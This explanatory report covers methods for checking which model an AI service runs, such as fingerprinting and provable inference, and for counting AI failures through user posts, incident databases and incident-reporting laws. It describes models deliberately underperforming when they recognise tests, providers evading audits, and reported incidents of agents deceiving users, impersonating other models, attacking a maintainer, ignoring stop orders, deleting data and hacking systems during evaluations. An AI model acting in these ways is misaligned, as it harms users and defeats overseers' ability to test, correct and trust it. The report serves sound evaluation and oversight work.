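Nobody outside the developer can run a reference copy of a closed model, but if another company resells access to it, an evaluator can compare the reseller's answers with those from a trusted endpoint. *KBF* (2026) takes this approach, using the limits of a model's knowledge as its fingerprint, and covers 16 commercial endpoints. No such comparison can confirm that the developer's own service runs the model it names. For that service, an evaluator can only test whether current answers come from the same distribution as earlier ones, which would not reveal that the service had run the wrong model from the start.

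Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe a cheap way to detect changes in a model behind an API. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and asked for one token, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. These log-probabilities vary even when the model hasn't changed, partly because they depend on which other requests the server is handling at the same time. The researchers therefore compared the averages from one set of 24 hourly samples with those from the next. In laboratory trials on small models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, though all the methods tested did poorly at detecting LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. A year of hourly checks would cost 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test.

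Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. They used a strict threshold, flagging a change only when the statistic they tracked rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, but they had no way to confirm any of the changes. Open-weight models made up most of the endpoints and accounted for 34 of the suspected changes. The researchers flagged one change across xAI's 14 endpoints and none across OpenAI's 19. When they asked providers about some of the earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

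Only 23 per cent of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities, and a provider can stop offering them. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. This ruled out one-token requests there, though OpenAI's own interface still allowed them.

In their 2026 paper, Chauvin and colleagues removed the need for log-probabilities by using "border inputs", prompts for which two or more next tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest temperature a model nearly always picks the top token, so for most prompts a small change in the weights has no visible effect. At a tie, the same change can make a model that used to alternate between two answers settle on one. To find such prompts, they sent random inputs three times each and kept those that drew more than one answer. For most commercial services this took fewer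 than 1,500 requests. They tried the method on 131 endpoints and report that it costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only output text.

Repeated testing produces more false alarms. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, run daily, will raise about 18 of them a year on a model that never changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) deals with this by combining evidence over time so that an evaluator can check the results or stop at any point while keeping the overall error rate within its limit.

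None of these methods can distinguish a new model from a new server, so an alarm is a reason to repeat a safety test. If an evaluator takes a fingerprint on the day of the test and it still matches months later, that is reasonable evidence that the old result still applies, at least to requests that the provider treats alike.

### When a provider recognises the test

A provider might give auditors the genuine model and other customers a cheaper substitute, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. In the mathematical description by Zhu and colleagues, the substitute answers each prompt x with probability q(x), and the genuine model answers otherwise. If q(x) is zero for every request the auditor sends, the auditor's data have the same distribution as data from an honest provider. No statistical test can flag this provider more often than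 it would flag an honest one, however many queries the auditor sends. This limit is more general than the result of Goyal, Cen and Ho, whose probes could not detect reversed answers from only a yes or no.

An auditor can respond by making test requests hard to distinguish from everyone else's. The formula for m depends on the fraction of the auditor's own requests that the substitute answers. Suppose a provider diverts 10 per cent of ordinary traffic to the substitute, but recognises nine in ten test requests and sends those to the advertised model. The substitute then answers only 1 per cent of the test requests, and the auditor needs ten times as many requests. If the provider recognises none of them, the auditor needs no extra requests.

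For this reason Zhu and colleagues took their prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and sent each one only once. They did not test their method against a provider that knew exactly how it worked. Chauvin and colleagues, who send the letter "x" every hour, accept that a provider could recognize this prompt and answer it consistently. They argue that doing so would risk visible inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would harm the provider's reputation more than an unannounced update would.

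Ordinary-looking questions don't help much if the account or payment details identify the evaluator. Volunteers who send the questions from their own accounts avoid this problem, because a provider could not give them special treatment without giving it to many ordinary customers too. Volunteers can also reveal changes aimed at particular people. Forethought warns that a company could in theory alter answers for one demographic group or a single person, and an auditor outside the group would never receive an altered answer. Crowdsourced data is messier, though, because volunteers have different settings and past conversations, which can change the answers, and some may submit made-up answers. Asking everyone to put the same questions in a fresh conversation removes some of that variation.

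The model may also recognise a test without the provider's help and underperform on purpose. It will still pass an identity test, because the same weights answer the test and the ordinary request. Disguising who sent the test is less useful here, because the content of a dangerous-capability test may reveal that it is a test. An evaluator can compare the model's behaviour on plainly artificial and realistic tasks, but the tasks will also differ in other ways, so a gap in behaviour would suggest deliberate underperformance without proving it.

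### Proving which weights produced an answer

With some cooperation from the provider, an evaluator can check individual answers instead of distributions. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts the statistical tests with checks that use a shared sampling seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. An evaluator with the seed and a copy of the weights can regenerate an answer and compare it with the one the provider returned. For closed models, the evaluator needs a method that keeps the weights secret.

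A provider can give evaluators cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a response. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains the method. The provider first commits to a model by publishing a short cryptographic fingerprint of its exact weights. For each reply, it then computes a proof that those weights produced those tokens. Anyone can check the proof against the fingerprint, and the proof reveals nothing about the weights. Anthropic released a prototype of such a system, FlashProve, in November 2026.

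Anthropic and its academic and industry partners tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Making the commitment takes about 39 minutes and then covers roughly 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds. Producing proofs takes 70 to 95 times as much computing time as running the model normally. FlashProve is still much faster than the only earlier proof for the same model, which took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, whereas FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on a single chip, as Constantin reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026).

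Providers may not need to prove every reply, which few would pay to do. FlashProve produces its proofs in batches after the replies are sent, as Razzaq explains in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026), so an evaluator could collect replies first and then demand proofs for a random few. A provider that had used another model for one of those replies could not produce a valid proof for it. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add 7 to 9.5 per cent to the computing bill. About 300 spot checks would give a 95 per cent chance of catching a provider that diverted 1 per cent of requests to another model, as long as the provider could not predict which replies would be checked.

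FlashProve is not ready for that yet. Razzaq reports a limit of 1,024 tokens per request, far too short for a long task by an AI agent. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress". The security guarantees come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, but the company does not promise that the technical paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. Pogorelec notes that somebody still has to compare the Lean statements by hand.

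Even a perfect version would need the developer to publish the fingerprint and produce the proofs. The evaluator would also need to know that the fingerprint belongs to the model in the developer's safety report. An outside evaluator could establish this by requesting proofs during its own tests and publishing the fingerprint with the results, so that customers could check later replies against it. Anyone could then check a company's claim that it tested the version now on sale. However, genuine weights can behave differently under different instructions. In 2025, modified standing instructions reached users of xAI's Grok chatbot on X three times, and a proof about the weights alone would not have detected the changes.

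Evaluators can also get evidence from hardware. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how some modern processors and AI chips can attest to which software they are running. Evaluators can then trust the developer less and the chip's manufacturer more, but the developer still has to use such chips and share the attestations. Developers also have a reason to want verifiable answers, because the same checks could expose an insider who had tampered with a model.

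## What do users' reports show that tests miss?

Even with proof of which model is answering, an evaluator has to decide what to ask it, and users together ask far more than anyone could plan for. Suppose a fault appears once in a million requests. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need to send about three million requests to be fairly sure of seeing it. Users of a service that handles 100 million requests a day would see it about 100 times a day.

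Users also give models things that a test rarely includes, such as a working mailbox, a company's live database or a conversation that lasts for months. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected hundreds of failures that people had posted on X. In one, xAI's Grok chatbot spent months giving a user ticket numbers and timelines from human review teams that did not exist. In another, an agent running on the Kimi model passed itself off as Anthropic's Claude Opus for seven hours. A test that ran through a list of questions in an afternoon would probably have missed both.

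But users can report only what they notice. Somebody whose agent deletes a folder will usually find out, but a voter who gets the wrong deadline from a chatbot may never know why their ballot didn't count. Testers in the election studies caught such errors because they had looked up the right answers first.

### Two faults that users noticed first

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within days, users were posting screenshots in which it praised absurd business plans and congratulated people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, and in a post-mortem on 2 May it confirmed that the update had made the model flatter its users. Results from the company's standard tests and from a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's manner was slightly off,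 but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

OpenAI thought that one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of flattery when they receive it, but it looked much worse in other people's screenshots. An evaluator who saw only the ratings might have concluded that the update was an improvement.

Users had been complaining about Claude's answers for weeks when Anthropic published a post-mortem on 17 September 2025 that identified three overlapping infrastructure bugs as the cause. The first, which began on 5 August, at first affected under 1 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests, and the company found the early reports hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access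 to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

Many users suspected Anthropic of weakening the model to save money, which the company denied. They were right that something had gone wrong, but they could not see the cause.

Both episodes are well known because the companies eventually agreed with the users. When users complain about a decline that never happened, no company publishes a post-mortem. Because of this selection effect, in which some events are more likely than others to be noticed or recorded, an evaluator who judged users' complaints by these two cases would trust complaints too much.

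### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, of the London think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, built the Loss of Control Observatory to search for such reports systematically, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what the developer or user wants. They also count "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only covert or only contrary to instructions, so most of their incidents may not be scheming in the full sense.

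The researchers searched X for posts made between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain a word suggesting either misbehaviour or alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared chat. The search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep any post it was unsure about, removed 94.6 per cent of them and left 183,420.

Claude Opus 4.6 then read each remaining post, including any text in its images, and scored its credibility from 0 to 9. A claim with no supporting evidence could score at most 2. A 5 required clear evidence of the behaviour that an ordinary mistake would explain less plausibly, though the evidence could be partial or the behaviour minor. A 7 meant that a sceptical expert would be concerned. The model was instructed to choose the lower score when in doubt.

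Only 895 posts scored 5 or more, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues had 698 incidents after merging duplicates. Of these, 516 (about three-quarters) scored exactly 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9.

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was good for such a subjective judgement. The experts scored 0.70 with each other, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against their consensus, the highest of nine models.

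However, the check on 52 posts does not show how many of the 895 posts were false alarms. The model rejected 99.5 per cent of the posts it read, so even a tiny error rate matters. If it wrongly accepted one in 400 unsuitable posts, about half of the 895 would be false alarms, and 52 posts are far too few to detect errors that rare.

Popular incidents also draw many posts. Of the 895, 112 were about a single OpenClaw agent that deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated orders to stop. The researchers first grouped posts with similar wording. They then merged groups if their posts named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days and the texts were at least loosely similar. Finally, they reviewed every group of three or more posts. The paper describes this review as manual, but its software list gives Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool used for it.

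This last step seems to have added some duplicates back. The researchers split five posts about the coding service Replit into five incidents, though they describe one as a round-up of several agents' mistakes and two as later reports of events already on the list. One event, the loss of more than 1,200 executives' records, appears to have made the news in July 2025, before the study began. A few such errors hardly affect a total of 698, but because the study dates an incident by its posts, renewed interest in an old failure can look like a new failure.

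Most of the harm was limited or easy to repair. But in one case Claude Code deleted an online service's entire infrastructure, including two and a half years of students' work, and in another an agent running a cryptocurrency fund gave about $270,000 in tokens to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that misunderstood instructions or poor judgement could explain the more serious cases better than scheming.

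### What a screenshot leaves out

Anyone can edit the text on a web page and take a screenshot of the result. The Observatory's scoring model marks down jokes, advertising and implausible claims, which removes careless fakes, but a competent forger would make the conversation plausible. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider chat-share links much safer because users cannot doctor them. But links can omit context. ChatGPT's, for instance, leave out the user's custom instructions, so a reader can't tell whether the user had told the chatbot to behave strangely.

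The one incident that scored 8 shows how much the instructions matter. In February 2026 an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular free library for drawing charts. After Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name. From the first reports, no one could rule out that the agent's owner had ordered the attack. The owner later shared the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions), which did not explicitly call for anything like it. This makes the incident considerably stronger evidence that the agent acted without being told to, although the owner had an obvious interest in looking blameless and no developer had confirmed the account.

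Many of the posts also rely on a confession from the model. In one, an agent recommended a design that kept it in a central role, then admitted to a "control bias" when the user challenged it. Such confessions are weak evidence, because a model that tends to agree with its user may also agree with an accusation. Shaffer Shane and colleagues similarly warn that chains of thought do not always reflect how a model reached its answer. Deleted files and altered permissions are better evidence because they don't depend on the model's description of itself.

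An evaluator can sometimes avoid relying on a user's report by repeating the request. If the failure recurs in, say, five of 100 runs, the evaluator has direct evidence of it, even if the original screenshot was fake. If it never recurs, the report may still be accurate, because the failure may have depended on the user's files, settings or earlier messages.

The choice of X brings its own problem. Its users include many programmers and AI enthusiasts, so coding agents feature heavily and uses in schools or hospitals hardly appear. X also belongs to the same corporate group as Grok, one of the products under observation, and the group could restrict the data at any time. (Collecting posts without permission raises legal questions as well.)

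### Is the behaviour becoming more common?

The Observatory's best-known result is that incidents rose 4.9-fold in five months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this with two measures of how much people were talking about the subject:

| Posts or incidents on X | 12 Oct to 12 Nov 2025 | 9 Feb to 12 Mar 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |
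| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Unique incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |

The number of incidents counted is N × r × s, where N is the number of AI sessions, r is the share of sessions with a failure, and s is the share of failures that somebody notices, posts and documents well enough to score 5. Only a rise in r would mean that the systems had become more likely to misbehave. If N tripled and s rose by about 63 per cent, the count would grow 4.9-fold even if r stayed the same.

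The comparison with other posts accounts for part of this. Incidents rose from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent of the screened posts. If people had only been talking more about AI misbehaviour, incidents should have grown about 1.7-fold, as the screened posts did. In a regression over the whole period, incidents grew by about 47 per cent a month, or roughly 27 per cent after the researchers controlled for the volume of posts. That remaining growth was far too large to be chance. False alarms by the scoring model don't explain the growth either, because at a constant error rate they would grow only as fast as the screened posts.

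Neither measure tracks how much people were using agents. Wider use is the most obvious alternative explanation for the rise, since a chatbot without tools cannot delete a database. OpenClaw, which let people run agents on their own computers, appeared in November 2025, and new coding models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google followed over the winter. The number of agent sessions could easily have tripled, which alone would account for the growth that the volume of posts does not explain. The matplotlib and email cases, which attracted wide attention in February 2026, may also have prompted users to share failures they would previously have ignored. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use or changed reporting could explain the rise, and that their method cannot reliably track how prone models are to scheme.

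The Observatory's later figures strengthen these doubts. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that it recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, and over 1,600 in the year to that point. But the earlier study had already found 319 in the 32 days to 12 March. If the method stayed the same, the monthly count fell by about half between March and June and then returned to roughly its old level. It's hard to believe that the models' behaviour improved that much and then deteriorated again within a month.

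Greater attention may explain part of the July jump. News broke that month that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped internal tests and hacked other firms, as covered in Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Users who had read about it may have checked their own agents more closely. But attention alone would tend to bring in minor cases, and a growing proportion of the Observatory's cases were more severe, as Eastern Eye also reports.

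Other sources also repeated the July count, and this repetition can look like independent support. *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, repeats the count and lists injury to persons among the harms. The Observatory had stressed that most of its incidents caused no significant real-world harm.

Users' reports don't include the total number of uses, which is needed to turn a count of failures into a rate. The best evidence would come from a developer that scored a random sample of agent sessions every month by the same rules and published the number of sessions. Outsiders could get weaker evidence by following a fixed group of users who submit all their sessions, good and bad. With the data already collected, they could also count incidents only from accounts that were active on X in both the first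 and the last month. That would remove the effect of new posters, but not the effect of existing posters who had started to use agents.

Developers hold more cases than users post. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes the first reports under OpenAI's new disclosure framework in September 2026. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to an Axios story quoted by Parekh (2026) in *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*. These numbers can't be compared directly with the Observatory's, because each company sees its own internal agents and decides for itself what counts as an episode.

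METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, none of them drawn from users' posts. METR took 18 from its own tests, 21 from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that asked for anonymity. The cases are better documented than most screenshots, and 25 involved both overreach and deception. But METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that the companies missed or did not disclose. Users' posts can reveal some such failures, though only in products on sale.

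### Collecting reports on purpose

Researchers can also ask users for their conversations. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao and colleagues offered free access to OpenAI's models on their own website to users who agreed to have their chats recorded, and published a million conversations. Because the researchers recorded everything, they could measure how often something happened as well as show examples, and OpenAI had no say in which conversations they kept. However, people who use a free research site are not typical customers, and they may hold back knowing that strangers will read their chats. Volunteers can instead export their history from an ordinary account or install a browser extension that copies chats as they happen. This captures more realistic use, but people who volunteer because something went wrong will make failures look more common than they are.

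A user who has found a specific fault needs somewhere to send it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and co-authors, 2025) proposes a standard flaw report, modelled on security researchers' reports of software bugs. The reporter records the system and its version, when the fault occurred, what happened, which policy it violates and how someone else could reproduce it. A screenshot on X usually lacks most of these details. The paper also proposes that developers run disclosure programmes covering more than security bugs, and that a coordinating body pass reports on, since a flaw in one company's model often affects others. For an outside evaluator, the coordinating body is probably the most valuable part of the scheme, because a developer could withhold damaging reports if they went only to it.

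Regulators also receive complaints, and developers cannot delete them. In 2025 the magazine WIRED obtained about 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT from the US Federal Trade Commission. Many were about ordinary problems such as subscriptions, but several people described delusions or paranoia that they believed the chatbot had caused or worsened. The commission had not verified these accounts. Two hundred complaints are very few for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but most people who have a bad experience would never think of writing to a regulator.

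Drug regulators have long faced the same difficulty. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their data to the British Yellow Card scheme, which lets patients report side effects themselves. A common way to analyse such reports when the total number of uses is unknown is the proportional reporting ratio, which divides the share of one product's complaints that concern a given problem by the same share for other products. Suppose 30 of 200 complaints about one AI agent concern deleted files, compared with 40 of 1,000 about all other agents. The shares are 15 and 4 per cent, so the ratio is 3.75. This gives an evaluator a good reason to test that agent first, though it doesn't prove that the agent deletes more files per session, and a single viral story can inflate the ratio.

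All these methods expose people's private conversations to some degree. In the summer of 2025, thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations appeared in search results, some with personal details, and OpenAI withdrew the option to make them searchable. Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed usernames before anyone examined the posts, and used only language models that do not retain inputs for training. But their published examples link to the original posts, so a reader can easily find out who wrote them. Logs from agents are even more sensitive because they may contain passwords, clients' files or emails from people who never agreed to take part. An evaluator can remove this material, but may then lose the instruction or file that would show whether the agent disobeyed its user or misunderstood the task.

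## What do incident databases count, and what do they leave out?

Users' posts are scattered and easy to delete, so several organisations keep lasting public collections of AI failures. An evaluator can search these collections for earlier cases of a fault.

The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), and anyone can submit a report. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an alleged event in which an AI system played a part in harming, or nearly harming, people, property or the environment. An editor must be able to say what happened and to whom, and must judge that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI. Editors normally leave out forecasts, service outages, and errors that stay inside a test. For example, an invented legal citation counts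 once a lawyer files it in court, but not if someone catches it in the draft.

These rules usually exclude events in which a built-in safeguard worked, so AIID can't show how often safeguards succeed. For example, if a robot starts to move dangerously and a worker cuts the power, the event counts as a near harm, but it usually doesn't if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) had 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). It has fewer incidents than reports because several reports can describe one incident. Its newest incident in mid-November was number 1828, though the true total is probably a little lower because editors retire the numbers of duplicates. The database lists only two incident editors, Atherton and McGregor, and credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, compared with 156 from anonymous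 submitters. The count therefore depends heavily on how many incidents one person can process. Editors added 101 incident numbers from August to October 2025 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2025) and 148 from May to July 2026 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026). Either more harm or more hours of editing could explain that 47 per cent rise.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has automated the work with its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Language models sort clusters of news articles from a company called Event Registry into incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible future harm) and unrelated events. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that the OECD does not independently verify the articles and is still developing a way for the public to submit cases.

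The total in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* rose from about 14,783 incidents and hazards in early May 2026 to about 18,935 by 10 November. The newest entries included a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. The OECD's software labelled both as hazards, but they still count towards the total.

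AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has a wider scope than AIID and covers topics such as misleading marketing and environmental damage. Anyone can submit an entry, and AIAAIC reviews submissions before publishing them. In May 2024 it had 905 entries and AIID had 657, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports that AIAAIC had 1,009 incidents and 411 issues by September 2024.

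MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify AIID's reports by cause, type of risk and severity, and does not collect its own. In a pilot described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers rated ten incidents and agreed only weakly on severity (weighted kappa 0.31). A chart of "severe incidents" therefore depends on a judgement that experts often disagree about, whether a person or a model makes it.

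### One entry for 700 failures

On 27 March 2026 the OECD monitor added an entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), based on 15 items about the Loss of Control Observatory's study of posts on X. Seven of the items are in Greek, and one comes from Democratic Underground, a political discussion forum. The study covered nearly 700 cases, but the monitor counts it as one incident. On 29 August OECD software also counted the Observatory's figure of more than 300 incidents in July as one incident.

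Adding the OECD's total to the Observatory's mixes units, because an "incident" may be one deleted folder or a press story about hundreds of failures. The two OECD entries also add two to the combined total, even though the Observatory had already counted the events they cover. A failure that made the news by itself could appear in the monitor twice, once as its own story and once within the story about the study. To combine the sources, an evaluator has to trace each entry back to the original event and count that event once.

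The incidents in AIID also vary in scale. Incident 1824 is a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. In Incident 1825, an autonomous bus in Japan hit a stone wall and nobody was hurt.

Duplicate entries can badly distort a trend. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the OECD monitor for American cases linking chatbots to self-harm. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an apparent rise of nearly tenfold. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. One likely cause of the duplicates is the monitor's four-day window for adding articles to an event. The OECD warns that its software may log later coverage, such as a report on a lawsuit, as a new event.

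### Why a rising total may not mean rising danger

Like users' posts, incident databases don't record the total number of uses, so a rising count may reflect wider use or more press coverage rather than greater danger per use. Aviation measures use in passenger miles, and deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”*. A count of crashes alone could not have shown this decline.

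Self-driving cars are one of the few AI products with a comparable figure. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with AIID's entries from January 2019 to February 2025. AIID never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12, and it was not statistically significant even after allowing for delays of up to six months in press coverage.

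Part of the mismatch arises because AIID also includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision. Even so, an evaluator who had only the press-based record would have learned almost nothing about which months had the most collisions. Abraham and colleagues also used the mileage figures to calculate AIID incidents per million miles. From late 2020 to late 2024, the monthly count was flat while the rate seemed to fall, though the fall could have been due to chance.

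Chatbots have no odometer, so Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate one. They asked how many conversations about suicide or self-harm American users had with chatbots, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them:

| Estimate for US users | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
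| Share with a bad response | 60 per cent | 33 per cent |

On these figures, the number of bad responses rose by two-thirds while the rate fell by almost half, so a campaigner and a company could each accurately quote the trend that suited it.

The estimate is rough. It assumes that all chatbots and their users resemble ChatGPT and its users, and when the researchers allowed for uncertainty, their model gave only a 59 per cent probability that the rate fell as use rose. The key inputs also came from OpenAI, which had published the share of users who showed signs of suicidal planning and its own grading of its models' answers. An evaluator who collects failures independently may still need the developer's data to calculate how often they occur.

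The OECD notes on its website that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share doesn't measure how often AI systems fail, because it also falls whenever journalists write more about AI for other reasons, such as a stock offering or a new model.

### Estimating what nobody recorded

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a netful, releasing them, and checking how many of the next netful have marks. This method, called capture-recapture, can in principle estimate how many incidents are missing from two databases:

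N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of incidents in the two databases, m is the number that appear in both, and N is the estimated total.

In a hypothetical example, database A holds 200 incidents, database B holds 150, and 30 appear in both. A therefore contains 30 of B's 150 incidents, or 20 per cent. If B's incidents are no more or less likely than others to appear in A, then A's 200 incidents are about 20 per cent of all incidents, and the total is about 1,000. The two databases hold 320 different incidents between them, which leaves about 680 that neither recorded.

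Now suppose that there were 1,000 incidents, but newspapers covered only 250 of them and both databases take their cases from newspapers. Database A finds 200 of the 250 and database B finds 150. If their editors choose independently from the press coverage, about 200 × 150 / 250 = 120 incidents will appear in both. The formula then gives 200 × 150 / 120 = 250, which estimates only the number of incidents that newspapers covered and omits the other 750.

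The real databases have this problem. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that AIID and AIAAIC draw mainly on news and trade media, and the OECD monitor uses only news. Combining AIID with the MIT tracker would be even worse, because every incident in the tracker comes from AIID. The formula would return AIID's own total, as if its editors had missed nothing.

Poor matching, by contrast, raises the estimate. If an evaluator failed to recognise half of the 120 shared incidents because the databases describe them differently, m would be 60 and the estimate would double to 500, which happens to be closer to the true figure.

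An evaluator would do better to pair a press-based database with records that don't depend on the press, such as collision reports or hospital records. Serious events would still be more likely to appear in both sources, which would make the estimate too low, so the evaluator should estimate serious and minor events separately. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) proposes six conditions for applying the method to incomplete logs of AI agents' actions, but all its data are synthetic.

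### What companies must report by law

Laws that require developers to report incidents could reveal failures that never reach a newspaper. The main ones are recent:

| Law | Who must report | To whom | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office | Since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
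| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring | National authorities | Originally August 2026; in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Since January 2026 |
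| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | The state | From 2027 |

In the EU, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

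California's definition is much narrower. SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and it recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm (the law sets the bar for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident);
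- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a cybersecurity evaluation, did not trigger compulsory reporting under SB 53, according to Goyal and colleagues. No one died or was injured, so two of the law's four categories of reportable incident could not apply. The deception category is more debatable, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to test hacking, not whether its models would evade its controls. But the developer is the first to judge whether its own incident qualifies. If California's file were the only record of AI failures, it could contain no reports for that month.

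AIID's wider definition covers much smaller events. In its newest entry as of mid-November, Incident 1828, AI agents tried to exploit Epoch AI's website and impersonated Epoch's staff during a safety evaluation run by the testing firm Trajectory Labs. The editors used Epoch's own incident report, so they did not have to wait for press coverage.

Outside evaluators cannot see most of the compulsory reports. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, but it exempts developers' reports from California's public records law. From 2027 the state will publish only an annual summary with the details anonymised. Mengesha and colleagues found no duty to publish the reports in New York or the EU either, and no body in the EU is responsible for compiling them.

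Incident reporting may increase. Australia's prime minister announced an AI safety regulator, which is to require rapid incident reports, after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June 2026. METR has called on companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Either measure would be more useful to evaluators if someone also published the logs, or at least the number of agent sessions they covered.

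### Claims that an entry can settle

One well-documented entry is enough to refute a claim that a type of failure never happens in practice. The evaluator should read the reports attached to the entry, because the AI Incident Database's editors record allegations without deciding whether they are true. A regulator's finding or a company's admission is much stronger evidence than an article that repeats a complaint.

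A database can also show that a failure came back after a company said it had fixed the problem. AIID records "responses", such as a recall or a model update, and "variants", which are separate incidents with the same system, similar causes and similar harm. An evaluator can look for a variant that happened after the repair, using the date of the event because an article published after the repair may describe an earlier incident. The evaluator must also check that the affected users had the repaired version.

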